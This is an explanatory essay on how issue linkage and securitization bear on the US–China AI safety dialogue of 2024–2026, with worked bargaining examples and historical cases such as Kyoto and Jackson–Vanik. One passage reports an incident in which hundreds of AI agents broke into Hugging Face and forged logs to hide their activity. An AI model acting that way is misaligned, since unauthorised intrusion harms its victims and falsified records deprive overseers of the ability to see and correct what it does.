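# Issue linkage, securitization and the US–China talks on AI safety

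## The US–China AI talks and what each side wants from them

The United States and China, the world's two leading AI powers, have talked on and off about the dangers of AI since 2024. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, dropped the subject for two years, and in September 2026 agreed on a new dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Over the same period the two countries fought a trade war and paused it, and Washington restricted which AI chips Chinese companies may buy. Negotiators have to discuss AI safety amid these other disputes.

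Two ideas from international relations help in thinking about the US–China talks on AI. Issue linkage means making an agreement on one issue depend on what happens on another, as when a government offers lower tariffs in return for a promise about AI. Securitization is the process by which leaders and their audiences come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Applying these ideas to the talks requires knowing who met, what they discussed and what each side wanted.

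### What is on the table

"AI safety" has no agreed definition in the talks, and the two governments stress different parts of it. American officials speak most about misuse by non-state actors, meaning criminals or terrorists who might use a powerful model to break into banks, for instance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in May 2026 that he wanted a protocol to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a Chinese academic account, observes that focusing on this threat steers the conversation away from what either state does with its own AI. Misuse by non-state actors is therefore probably the easiest topic to start with.

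Loss of human control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. Diplomats had a real example by the summer of 2026. Chen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, that nearly 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July and forged logs to hide their activity. By then, China's cyberspace regulator was publicly warning of "extreme AI loss of control risks".

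Accidents matter to the two governments mainly because one side may misread them. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, worry that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Military use covers autonomous weapons and the role of AI in nuclear decisions, and the state magazine Beijing Review (2026) put both near the top of its list of dangers. Military use is likely to be the hardest part of the agenda, since any limit on it binds the governments themselves. Past arms-control talks offer only partial guidance because, according to Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, they dealt chiefly with states threatening other states, whereas private companies drive AI development in the United States.

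Export controls are rules that require a company to get a government licence before selling listed goods or technology abroad. The relevant ones cover advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. One example is Nvidia's H200, a chip one step below the company's best. According to Fudan University, the US Commerce Department had by May 2026 approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, of up to 75,000 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total. But rules from January 2026 require that the US government receive a share of the revenue and that the chips pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears in Beijing of tampering and hidden backdoors. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none of the chips to Chinese firms. President Trump said the Chinese "chose not to" buy because they wanted to develop their own. According to the Fudan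 account, this mistakes the effect for the cause, and the licence conditions are to blame. Either way, a chip licence may be worth much less to China than the number of chips approved suggests.

A trade concession is something one government gives the other on commerce that it could have withheld. Four kinds come up again and again between Washington and Beijing:

- Tariff cuts, such as the one the two sides worked out in September 2026 on $30 billion of goods in each direction.
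- Purchases. In May 2026 China committed to buy 200 Boeing aircraft and $17 billion a year of American farm goods, according to NewKerala's *White House Reveals Major US-China Trade and Iran Accords, Omits Taiwan* (2026).
- Supply of rare earths, the metals that go into magnets and electronics. China restricted their export in 2025 in answer to US tariffs. In May 2026 it undertook to address American concerns about shortages, and the White House named yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium as examples, as Financial News (2026) reported.
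- Chip licences.

Unlike the rest of the list, such as soybeans and aircraft, chip licences can influence how dangerous AI becomes, because the number of advanced chips in China affects which models Chinese laboratories can build.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold formal government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation was led by the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's delegation came under the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania. These details come from Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which adds that neither side put its arms control officials in charge of the talks.

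In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes that the Americans came for a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks AI could cause, while the Chinese hoped to get export controls lifted. Singer adds that Washington rejected easing chip controls in return for safety commitments. Fudan University describes the same meeting in more general terms, as a constructive exchange on AI risks, global governance and "other respective concerns".

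Singer attributes the failure to these mismatched expectations. Asia Society argues that the channel did not outlast the change of president in January 2025 because generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran it, and no institution with technical capacity and authority over advanced models had a stake in it. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts, whereas Asia Society finds technical expertise "sorely lacking". Perhaps policy officials led a team that included some specialists. The two explanations are compatible, since Singer's accounts for how little the meeting produced and Asia Society's for why nobody revived the talks afterwards.

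In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva dialogue with this agreement, while Asia Society, writing in mid-2026, counts it as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The agreement is a statement of principle and gives neither side a way to check on the other. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the effort "modest", which seems fair. The new Trump administration never put the planned second round on its agenda.

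### From Beijing to New York, 2026

Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026 restarted the process. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," Bessent told CNBC, adding that the United States was able to hold the talks because it was in the lead. Four days after the visit, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society noted that Washington issued no matching statement. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the summit mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, writes that Washington promoted deals after the summit while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

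Chips were a background issue at the summit but never quite part of the agenda. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Bloomberg they were "not a major topic of discussion". Trump first said that the subject had not come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that".

On 21 July Reuters reported that the two governments were planning a dialogue. According to Asia Times, the risks of frontier models (the most capable ones) and the protection of intellectual property were set to top the agenda for the September summit. Chinese state media and commentators saw the American interest in talks as a sign of weakness. They argued that Washington feared losing its advantage to China, which had just signed up 28 countries as AI partners at a conference in Shanghai.

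Chen reported, citing people briefed on the planning, that by early September Washington wanted cooperation on monitoring cyberattacks by AI. It had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent such attacks. It also planned to complain about distillation, the training of a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing to American models. Chen also reported that Chinese officials kept stressing the importance of the talks and saw them as a major deliverable of the leaders' summit. Chinese officials doubted that the United States regulated its own most advanced models enough, and a blog with ties to state media insisted that any limits apply equally to both countries.

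The meeting took place on Sunday 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent and Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng, who came with China's international trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, and a deputy finance minister, Liao Min. They talked from around 10:30 a.m. until just before 8 p.m. On the way out, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Greer talked to them about tariffs and the new Board of Trade, a body for managing trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive. Sedensky (2026) reported both men's remarks for the Associated Press in *Bessent*.

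Greer also said that US export controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI consultations, according to *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) in the Chinese business magazine Caixin. Yet *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests when he arrived in Washington three days later. American negotiators could keep chips out of the AI session but not out of that week's wider diplomacy.

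China presented the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed it within "consultations on economic and trade issues", and the Commerce Ministry announced in Beijing on 24 September that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI.

### The September agreement

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. In public, the two presidents did not sound close to any agreement. Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

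Both governments published their results within a day of the visit's end. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. China issued an eight-point list, which CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) reproduces in full. Trade is the fifth point and AI is the seventh.

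| | American text, as quoted by Yonhap | Chinese text, from CCTV News |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A communication channel for AI incidents |
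| Tariffs | Better treatment for $30 billion of nonsensitive goods in each direction | A reciprocal "$30 billion" tariff-cut arrangement |
| Rare earths | Work continues so that shipments "return to appropriate levels" | No mention |
| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million tonnes in both 2027 and 2028 | No mention |

The most visible difference between the two governments' texts is the name for AI. Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House reported that the two sides had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese text uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, as does the English version in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference doesn't seem to be substantive. The texts otherwise match closely on AI, more so than on trade, where each government lists the gains it cares about. Both also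 refer to the "next" meeting, which suggests that the two governments count the New York session as the first round.

Bessent's proposal in New York was for a notification mechanism for incidents affecting national security, which suggests each side would tell the other when something went wrong. The presidents agreed instead on a communication channel for incidents in general, which doesn't by itself oblige either side to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give.

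Trade and AI thus appear in the same documents, but neither government describes the dialogue as conditional on tariffs, purchases or chips. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the visit also led to plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries and a two-month extension of the trade truce. With such a short extension, tariffs would soon be up for negotiation again.

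Beijing was careful not to present the bilateral channel as a change of policy. On 28 September a foreign reporter suggested to the Foreign Ministry that the new mechanism followed the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings, rather than the broad multilateral approach China had long promoted. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. Three days later, a China Economic Net commentary, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), welcomed the dialogue and criticized technology and trade barriers for reducing the room for cooperation.

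### The same officials for tariffs and AI

Diplomats and national security staff ran the AI talks in 2024, but finance and trade teams are running them in 2026. Trump had put Bessent in charge of the trade negotiations, and Asia Society describes the AI dialogue as growing out of them. Another reason was that the White House post of AI czar had been empty since David Sacks left it in March. The Treasury has little history in AI policy, and Bessent's staff is small. He Lifeng oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States. A more senior colleague, Ding Xuexiang, is responsible for technology and AI policy, and Beijing reportedly considered him for the talks as well.

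So the same officials were already discussing AI and trade in the same meetings before anyone proposed exchanging concessions on one for concessions on the other. He Lifeng discusses an AI incident channel with the same man he bargains with over tariffs. That makes an exchange easier to arrange, because nobody has to persuade a second ministry to give something up. It also makes it easier for a dispute over one subject to spread to the other. On 7 November, ahead of the leaders' next meeting in Shenzhen, He Lifeng protested against recent US economic restrictions in a video call with Bessent and Greer, according to a headline in Yicai's *外交部：中美双方就两国元首互动保持着密切沟通* (2026). Still, the officials don't have to bargain over both subjects together. Greer's remark in New York shows that the same people can rule a topic out of one conversation and take it up in another.

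The two sides' aims also appear to allow a trade. The American requests concern the behaviour of AI developers: warnings about incidents, help against cyberattacks and an end to distillation. China's largest request concerns chips, which a Fudan University paper calls the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. On that reading, Beijing already links chips to AI safety, even if the New York agenda left them out. Other Chinese aims would require smaller concessions from Washington. Chinese scholars ask for reciprocity, meaning that China should help set the terms of any risk assessment rather than merely submit to American ones.

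This leaves two questions. When does tying AI safety to tariffs, purchases or chips bring an agreement closer, and when does it give each side another way to block it? And if Washington and Beijing both treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, can their engineers and safety testers still hold technical talks separate from the rivalry?

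## Issue linkage: how joining two issues can make a deal possible

Governments often reject an agreement that would leave them slightly worse off, even if it would help the other side a great deal. If Washington wants an AI safety accord more than Beijing does, Beijing has little reason to sign unless it gets something else it wants in return. Economists and political scientists have studied such exchanges since the 1970s, mostly in trade, alliances and environmental treaties.

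### What counts as linkage

Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) requires that one state's policy be contingent on another's behaviour in a different area, so putting two subjects on the same agenda is not enough. Bessent and He Lifeng discussed tariffs and AI in the same building in September 2026, but that becomes linkage only if one of them makes his position on tariffs depend on the answer about AI. Jepsen's *Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed*, a study of the climate talks, defines linkage slightly differently, as the simultaneous negotiation of several issues for joint settlement. Like Stein's "contingent", "joint settlement" excludes issues that are only discussed together.

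Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that in most of the famous cases of issue linkage, a country was trying to extend its bargaining power, or its veto, from one area to others. They added another motive from the economics of exchange. Two countries can trade concessions on different issues, much as two people swap goods, and so complete agreements that would otherwise fail. The concession then serves as a side payment, something given on another issue to win consent to a deal that the recipient would otherwise refuse.

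In *Why Collaborate?*, Haas (1980) focused more on knowledge. He argued that governments decide which issues belong together partly by what they understand about the world, so the issues change as that understanding changes. This work introduced the distinction between tactical linkage, where the issues are connected only because a negotiator has tied them together, and substantive linkage, where the issues affect each other, so that settling one changes the stakes of the other. Druckman and Wagner still sort linkages this way in *The Role of Issues in Negotiation*, a review of experiments and case studies.

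President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger used tactical linkage to get Japan to accept limits on its textile exports, tying textiles to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese prefecture then under American occupation. They refused to link security to textiles with Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, even though these posed a similar threat to the American textile industry and Washington had similar leverage over them. Tying soybean purchases to an AI safety accord would also be tactical, while tying chips to it would be at least partly substantive, since chip supply itself affects AI safety.

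Stein's own classification turns on how the linkage comes about. He modelled it with games in which two states each choose between two policies:

- In mutual linkage, each state would do best by ignoring the other, but both end up worse off than they need to be. Each therefore makes its own restraint conditional on the other's.
- In threat-induced linkage, a state that dislikes the present situation threatens to act against its own immediate interest unless the other changes course.
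- In coerced linkage, one state's best policy depends on what the other does, so it has to follow. Stein suggests this as one possible reason why small allies can have so much influence over large ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China are considering two proposals, a safety accord and a US trade concession. The invented numbers below show how much better or worse off each government would consider itself than with no deal.

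| | United States | China | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety accord alone | +4 | −1 | China refuses |
| Concession alone | −2 | +3 | The United States refuses |
| Both together | +2 | +2 | Both accept |

The package works because Washington gains more from the accord (4) than it loses from the concession (2), and Beijing gains more from the concession (3) than it loses from the accord (1). Each government compares only its own gains and losses, so nobody has to compare American points with Chinese ones. McKibben (2008), in *THE EFFECTS OF ISSUE LINKAGE ON STATE BARGAINING STRATEGIES*, calls this structure "offsetting distributional patterns". The states care most about different issues, so each can give way where it cares less.

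If the United States can grant part of the concession, many deals are possible. Let *s* be the share it grants, from 0 to 1. The United States then gets 4 − 2*s* and China gets −1 + 3*s*. The United States gains at any share, but China gains only if *s* is above one third. Shares above one third therefore make up what negotiation scholars call the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that all sides prefer to no deal. With half the concession, for example, the United States gets 3 and China gets 0.5. Linkage creates this zone, but it also gives the two sides a new disagreement over the share, since the United States will want it near one third and China will want the full concession.

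The concession doesn't have to be worthwhile on its own. If the United States lost 3 from it and China gained only 2, the concession would be wasteful, but the full package would still leave each side with +1. If the United States lost 5, the package would leave it at −1 and would fail however much China gained.

### What the example takes for granted

Adding up the rows makes sense only if the issues are separable, meaning that the value of settling one doesn't depend on how the other is settled. The issues aren't separable if, for example, a concession makes AI more dangerous, because that changes the value of the accord.

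The example also assumes that both governments know all the numbers. In practice China has a reason to overstate how much the accord would hurt. If it claims a loss of 2 and the Americans believe it, it can hold out for more than two thirds of the concession. If it claims a loss of 4, even the full concession looks inadequate and the Americans may leave the talks, although a deal was available. Jepsen reports that pessimists about linkage expect this kind of behavior, with negotiators withholding information, repeatedly reopening issues and holding talks hostage. But a second issue can also make some statements more believable. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) works out how states can reveal which of two issues matters more to them. A government with only one issue to discuss can always say that the issue is vital. If it is negotiating over both chips and tariffs, saying that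 it cares most about chips means admitting that it cares less about tariffs, which weakens its position in the tariff talks.

Finally, each side has to keep its promise. If China accepts the concession and then ignores the accord, it gets +3 instead of +2, and the United States is left with −2. If China complies but the United States withdraws the concession, the United States gets +4 instead of +2, and China is left with −1. If both cheat, both get zero. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, so the package that both would agree to is a prisoner's dilemma. *Levels of Linkage*, a study of how states reach consensus in bodies such as the European Union, also treats vote trading, in which states exchange support across separate agreements, as hard to carry out. Linkage may be part of the solution, because a government can withdraw its concession when the other breaks the accord.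 That works only if the government can detect the breach and the concession can be reversed.

### How an extra issue can wreck a deal

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined what happens when negotiators add or subtract issues. Adding an issue can create or enlarge a zone of possible agreement, but it can also shrink or destroy that zone, or let the stronger side extract more. Sebenius also warned about complexity, unforeseen connections between issues and the amount of information negotiators need. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the early theorists of linkage already stressed these transaction costs.

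Adding an issue can sink a deal by bringing in a domestic group with a veto. Suppose the accord in the example is instead worth +4 to the United States and +1 to China, so both would sign it on its own. Their negotiators add the concession anyway, perhaps to make Beijing more enthusiastic, and the package is worth +2 to the United States and +4 to China. Both governments still want it. But if the concession needs a vote in Congress, and the members who decide listen mainly to the industry that would lose from it, they will vote it down. The accord then fails too, although nobody objected to the accord itself.

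In principle, the added issue could also bring in supporters. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee studied American environmental groups' positions on trade deals with environmental terms. Lee argues that linkage widens domestic support only when the groups concerned have the capacity to enforce it, which depends on whether they can rely on international organizations to gather information about compliance. An industry hurt by a tariff cut is sure of its loss as soon as the cut takes effect, while people who care about AI safety have to trust that the other country will honour the accord.

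Rewarding cooperation can also encourage states to create disputes. Suppose China expects the United States to offer something to end any dispute. It restricts exports of a mineral, which leaves the United States 2 points worse off and China 0.5 points worse off, then offers to lift the restriction in exchange for a concession worth 1 point. The United States is a point better off if it accepts, and China gains overall from a dispute it created. The United States can do the same by imposing a tariff and later offering to remove it as a "concession". Stein traces the use of the word "blackmail" for such situations to a 1959 work by Daniel Ellsberg.

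Outsiders can't easily tell whether a government adopted a restriction for its own sake or to bargain it away later. By 2026 China's rare earth restrictions and the American tariffs that provoked them were both bargaining chips. Both governments could have learned from this even if neither planned it. Trade negotiators have long known about the problem. When governments launched the Uruguay Round of world trade talks in 1986, they pledged not to take trade measures designed to improve their negotiating positions. A similar pledge would be useful before any exchange of AI commitments for trade relief.

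Negotiators can also make a deal more likely by removing an issue. *To Link or Not to Link?* (2014) treats adding and removing issues as two versions of the same tactic, with states choosing between them based on the effects of an agreement and the consequences of failure. Greer removed an issue when he kept chip controls out of the New York consultations. That protected the AI talks from a subject on which Washington did not want to compromise, but it also removed the concession China wanted most.

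### A promise: Russia and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. It could take effect only after ratification by enough of these countries to account for 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After President George W. Bush pulled the United States out in 2001, the treaty could not reach that threshold without Russia, which accounted for about 17%. The European Union badly wanted the treaty. Russia was lukewarm, and Andrei Illarionov, President Putin's economic adviser, campaigned against it. But Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), and it needed the EU's agreement on terms to do so.

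In May 2004, at a summit in Moscow, the EU signed a bilateral deal backing Russia's entry to the WTO. The EU had earlier pressed Russia to raise its low domestic gas prices much more, but settled for gradual increases. Putin said the same day that the EU's flexibility on the WTO could only help Russia's attitude to the Kyoto Protocol, and promised to speed up ratification. The Russian parliament approved the protocol in October, and it took effect in February 2005.

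This is close to the worked example. Each side conceded the issue it cared less about, and no text made one step legally conditional on the other. The EU moved first and had to trust Russia for five months. Russia received only the EU's support, and other countries' objections kept it out of the WTO until 2012.

It is less certain how much the linkage achieved. Russian industry had shrunk so much in the 1990s that the country's emissions were far below its Kyoto limit, and Russia could hope to sell the unused allowance. Ratification may therefore have required almost no sacrifice. If so, the EU rewarded Russia for something it might have done anyway, and Russia delayed partly to get more in return. The case shows that a promise on trade can accompany, and probably hasten, a concession on an unrelated treaty. It provides little evidence about whether such a promise could secure a concession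 that the recipient considers a major sacrifice, such as limits on its most advanced AI.

### A threat: the Jackson–Vanik amendment

In October 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a trade agreement that would give Soviet goods the low tariffs Washington gave most countries. Two months earlier, Moscow had begun charging educated emigrants a heavy exit tax, which fell mainly on Jews who wanted to leave for Israel. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik responded with an amendment denying those low tariffs and government credits to communist countries that restricted emigration. President Ford signed it into law in January 1975 as part of the Trade Act. The Soviet government rejected the 1972 agreement within two weeks.

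| Year | Jewish emigrants from the Soviet Union (approximate) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 32,000 | Trade agreement signed; exit tax introduced |
| 1973 | 35,000 | Moscow stops collecting the tax as Congress debates |
| 1974 | 21,000 | Negotiations over the amendment |
| 1975 | 13,000 | Amendment in force; trade agreement rejected |
| 1979 | 51,000 | Arms treaty signed; hopes of better trade terms |
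| 1984 | Under 1,000 | Relations at a low after the invasion of Afghanistan |
| 1989 | Over 70,000 | Gorbachev's reforms |

The threat seems to have worked best before Congress carried it out. Moscow stopped collecting the exit tax in 1973, while it could still hope for lower tariffs. Once it had lost that hope, it had less to gain from letting people leave, and by 1975 emigration had fallen by more than 60% from its 1973 level. The law doesn't explain the whole fall, which began in 1974, before Ford signed it. It doesn't explain much of the later peaks either, because it was in force in 1979, 1984 and 1989, and the number of emigrants varied by a factor of more than seventy across those years. The general state of relations and Soviet domestic politics explain these swings better.

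The demand also became harder to meet when Jackson publicly announced a target of 60,000 emigrants a year, because honoring what had been a quiet understanding would now look like surrender. Congress capped government credits to the Soviet Union at a low level, so Moscow would have received less for giving in. The trade agreement collapsed in the way described above, because the amendment brought a new issue into the trade talks and gave a veto to the legislators who cared about it.

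The worked example also helps explain why threats are so fragile. Suppose that the United States, instead of offering a concession, threatens a tariff that would make China lose 3 and the United States lose 1. If China believes the threat, it signs the accord and loses 1 instead of 3. But if China refuses, the United States loses 1 by imposing the tariff and nothing by letting the matter drop, so China has some reason to doubt the threat. Even a successful threat leaves China at −1, compared with +2 under the promise, and gives it every reason to do as little as the accord allows. Threats look like less of a burden than they are because the side making one bears a loss when the threat fails, whereas a promise has to be kept when it works. Stein adds that it matters whether the threatened act can be reversed, as a tariff can but the killing of a hostage can't.

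Whether something is a promise or a threat also depends on what the other side thinks it already has. Jackson–Vanik was formally an offer of ordinary tariffs in return for letting people leave, but Soviet leaders thought their concessions in 1972 had already secured those tariffs. American officials in 2026 may likewise see a chip licence or a tariff cut as a generous concession, while Chinese officials see it as the partial removal of a penalty that Washington had no right to impose.

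### Trade offers in alliance negotiations

Two cases can't settle whether linkage generally makes agreement more likely. Studies of completed treaties have a basic flaw, since they leave out talks that collapsed even though a government had offered a link. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) therefore collected failed negotiations as well. He took successful military alliances from an existing database of treaties and searched diplomatic histories for European alliance talks that failed. This produced 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945, of which 127 (41%) failed.

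Alliance talks are a good test of issue linkage because governments usually negotiate alliances separately from trade, so an offer of trade cooperation is a deliberate link. Poast used a method called matching, pairing negotiations that included such an offer with similar ones that did not and comparing how often each group reached agreement. In negotiations from 1860 to 1945, the offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points, a result also reported in Poast's doctoral dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*.

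That figure is probably too high. Historians may not have recorded every offer that governments made in failed talks, and the missing offers would make linkage look more effective than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data was 23 points. The estimates also rest on very few events, because he found only twelve offers of trade and eight of aid across all 308 negotiations.

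Poast later ran the same kind of comparison on the period from 1815 to 1859, pairing negotiations by features such as military size, shared borders and whether a war was near. In these negotiations, a trade offer lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points. He urged great caution because the sample was so small, but his explanation is plausible. Before Britain and France signed their free trade treaty in 1860, most European governments did not much value open trade. In 1816, for example, Britain offered to help Spain put down colonial rebellions if Spain opened its colonies to trade, and Spain refused. James Morrow had already raised a theoretical worry in 1992 that the other side may read an offer of linkage as a sign of weakness and hold out for more. Some Chinese commentators read the American interest in AI talks this way in the summer of 2026.

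The lesson about valued concessions applies quite well to Washington and Beijing, since a chip licence that Beijing distrusts may be worth as little to it as open trade was to Spain. The size of the effect is a poor guide to US–China talks, because countries negotiating an alliance usually fear a common enemy and want each other to be strong, so a trade deal that enriches one partner benefits both. Between rivals, one side's gain may harm the other. In the worked example, the concession would then harm the United States more the more it helped China. Like AI talks, though, alliance talks concern national survival, and Poast's results at least show that governments will sometimes accept a commercial inducement when the stakes are that high.

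### Package deals in farm trade

*International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis 2004) studies American attempts to get Japan and the European Union to open their farm markets. Farm lobbies in both places were strong enough to block most concessions. The proposed remedy was to put farm and industrial goods in one package, so that exporters who wanted the industrial part would lobby for the farm part too. The working-paper version, *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis 2001), analyses 267 negotiations between 1970 and 1999, each over one commodity or group of commodities, and sorts the outcomes into no, minor or major liberalization.

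Davis scored the strength of linkage from 0 to 3. Talks about agriculture alone scored 0, and loosely connected talks on several sectors 1. The Tokyo Round of trade talks (1973–1979), where countries could pick among ten separate agreements, scored 2. The Uruguay Round (1986–1994) scored 3 because its members had to accept or reject everything as a single undertaking. A few legal disputes that joined farm and industrial complaints also scored 3. Davis then used the model to estimate how each feature changed the probability of major liberalization, with everything else at its average. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

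| Feature of the talks | Japan, percentage points | EU, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest linkage instead of none | +70 (45 to 86) | +41 (16 to 62) |
| Strongest American threat instead of none | +38 (9 to 62) | No significant effect |
| A legal ruling against the policy | +66 (49 to 78) | No significant effect |

The table's results for threats are consistent with the Jackson–Vanik case. Threats helped in Japan, but mainly when the ruling Liberal Democratic Party was secure. When faced with a specific threat, the government had a 15% chance of making a major concession if the party held 40% of the seats in the lower house, and a 74% chance if it held 60%. Davis argues that a secure party could risk angering some farmers. The party's strength made no such difference to the effect of linkage, presumably because a package gives politicians benefits they can point to when they make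 unpopular concessions.

The credibility of the link mattered as much as having both issues on the agenda. In 1990 Latin American delegations walked out of a Uruguay Round meeting in Brussels, saying they would not negotiate on anything until the richer countries made a serious offer on agriculture. A year later Arthur Dunkel, who headed the trade organization running the talks, combined every part of the negotiation in one draft text. Japan's exporters' association endorsed it at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. Japan later ended its ban on rice imports. By contrast, at a 1998 meeting of Asia-Pacific governments, where the rules let each country choose what to accept, Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its businesses mostly kept quiet.

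Negotiating the issues as a package meant that a dispute over one could delay the rest. Schoppa recalls in *Agricultural Trade* that the Tokyo Round treated agriculture as a side issue and made great progress on manufactured goods. In the Uruguay Round, the walkout over farming held up everything else.

The 70 and 41 points may reflect more than the effect of linkage itself. Davis measured the setting in which governments negotiated, not whether anyone made a particular offer. Almost all the cases in the top category, about 21 Japanese and 26 European, come from the Uruguay Round, so the estimates would also reflect anything else unusual about that round, including the general enthusiasm for free markets around 1990. The commodities were also part of the same final bargain, so they are not really independent evidence. The case histories make it fairly believable that the package mattered,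 but the exact figures are less trustworthy.

Davis studied US allies that held elections and negotiated within a permanent organization with over a hundred members. The 2026 talks are between rivals and lack these conditions. They would score about 1 on Davis's scale, since nothing formally ties the AI dialogue to tariffs. Beijing is also less exposed to open lobbying than Tokyo was. The mechanism is most likely to work on the American side. If farm purchases or aircraft orders depended on progress in the AI dialogue, farmers and Boeing would have a reason to care about AI safety and to complain to Congress if the dialogue broke down.

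## Linkage as enforcement, and how disputes spread

Once the United States and China had agreed to the package of a safety accord and a trade concession, each would gain by breaking its half, and no court could make either comply. But a government can threaten to punish a violation in one area by ending cooperation in another. Conconi (2018) calls this enforcement linkage in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, a survey of economic research. For example, the World Trade Organization once gave Ecuador permission to ignore its obligations to protect European intellectual property, in retaliation for the European Union's policy on bananas (Limão, *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, 2002).

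### Why a promise can hold without a court

In a prisoner's dilemma such as this package, two players who meet only once both cheat. If they expect to meet again, each also has to consider how the other will respond to cheating next time. The simplest punishment is a grim trigger, in which a player cooperates until the other cheats and then never cooperates again.

Suppose a government gains *c* points each round from cooperation on an issue, but cheating gains it *t* points once and nothing after that. Governments care less about later rounds, so a point in the next round is worth only δ points now, where δ is between 0 and 1, and a point in the round after that is worth δ². Limão interprets δ as a mixture of patience and the probability that the relationship lasts another round, so a government that expects relations to collapse soon has a low δ, however patient it is.

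The value of cooperating forever is *c* + δ*c* + δ²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if this is at least as much as a cheater can get:

*c*/(1 − δ) ≥ *t*

If δ is 0.6, cooperating forever is worth 2.5 times *c*. The table applies this to invented numbers for trade and AI safety. In the rows marked "tied", cheating on either issue ends cooperation on both.

| | *c* | *t* | Value of cooperating | Does cooperation hold? |
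|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 4 | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| Safety alone | 2 | 6 | 5 | No |
| Trade and safety, tied | 6 | 13 | 15 | Yes |
| Trade alone, after trade sours | 3 | 7 | 7.5 | Yes |
| Trade and safety, tied, after trade sours | 5 | 13 | 12.5 | No |

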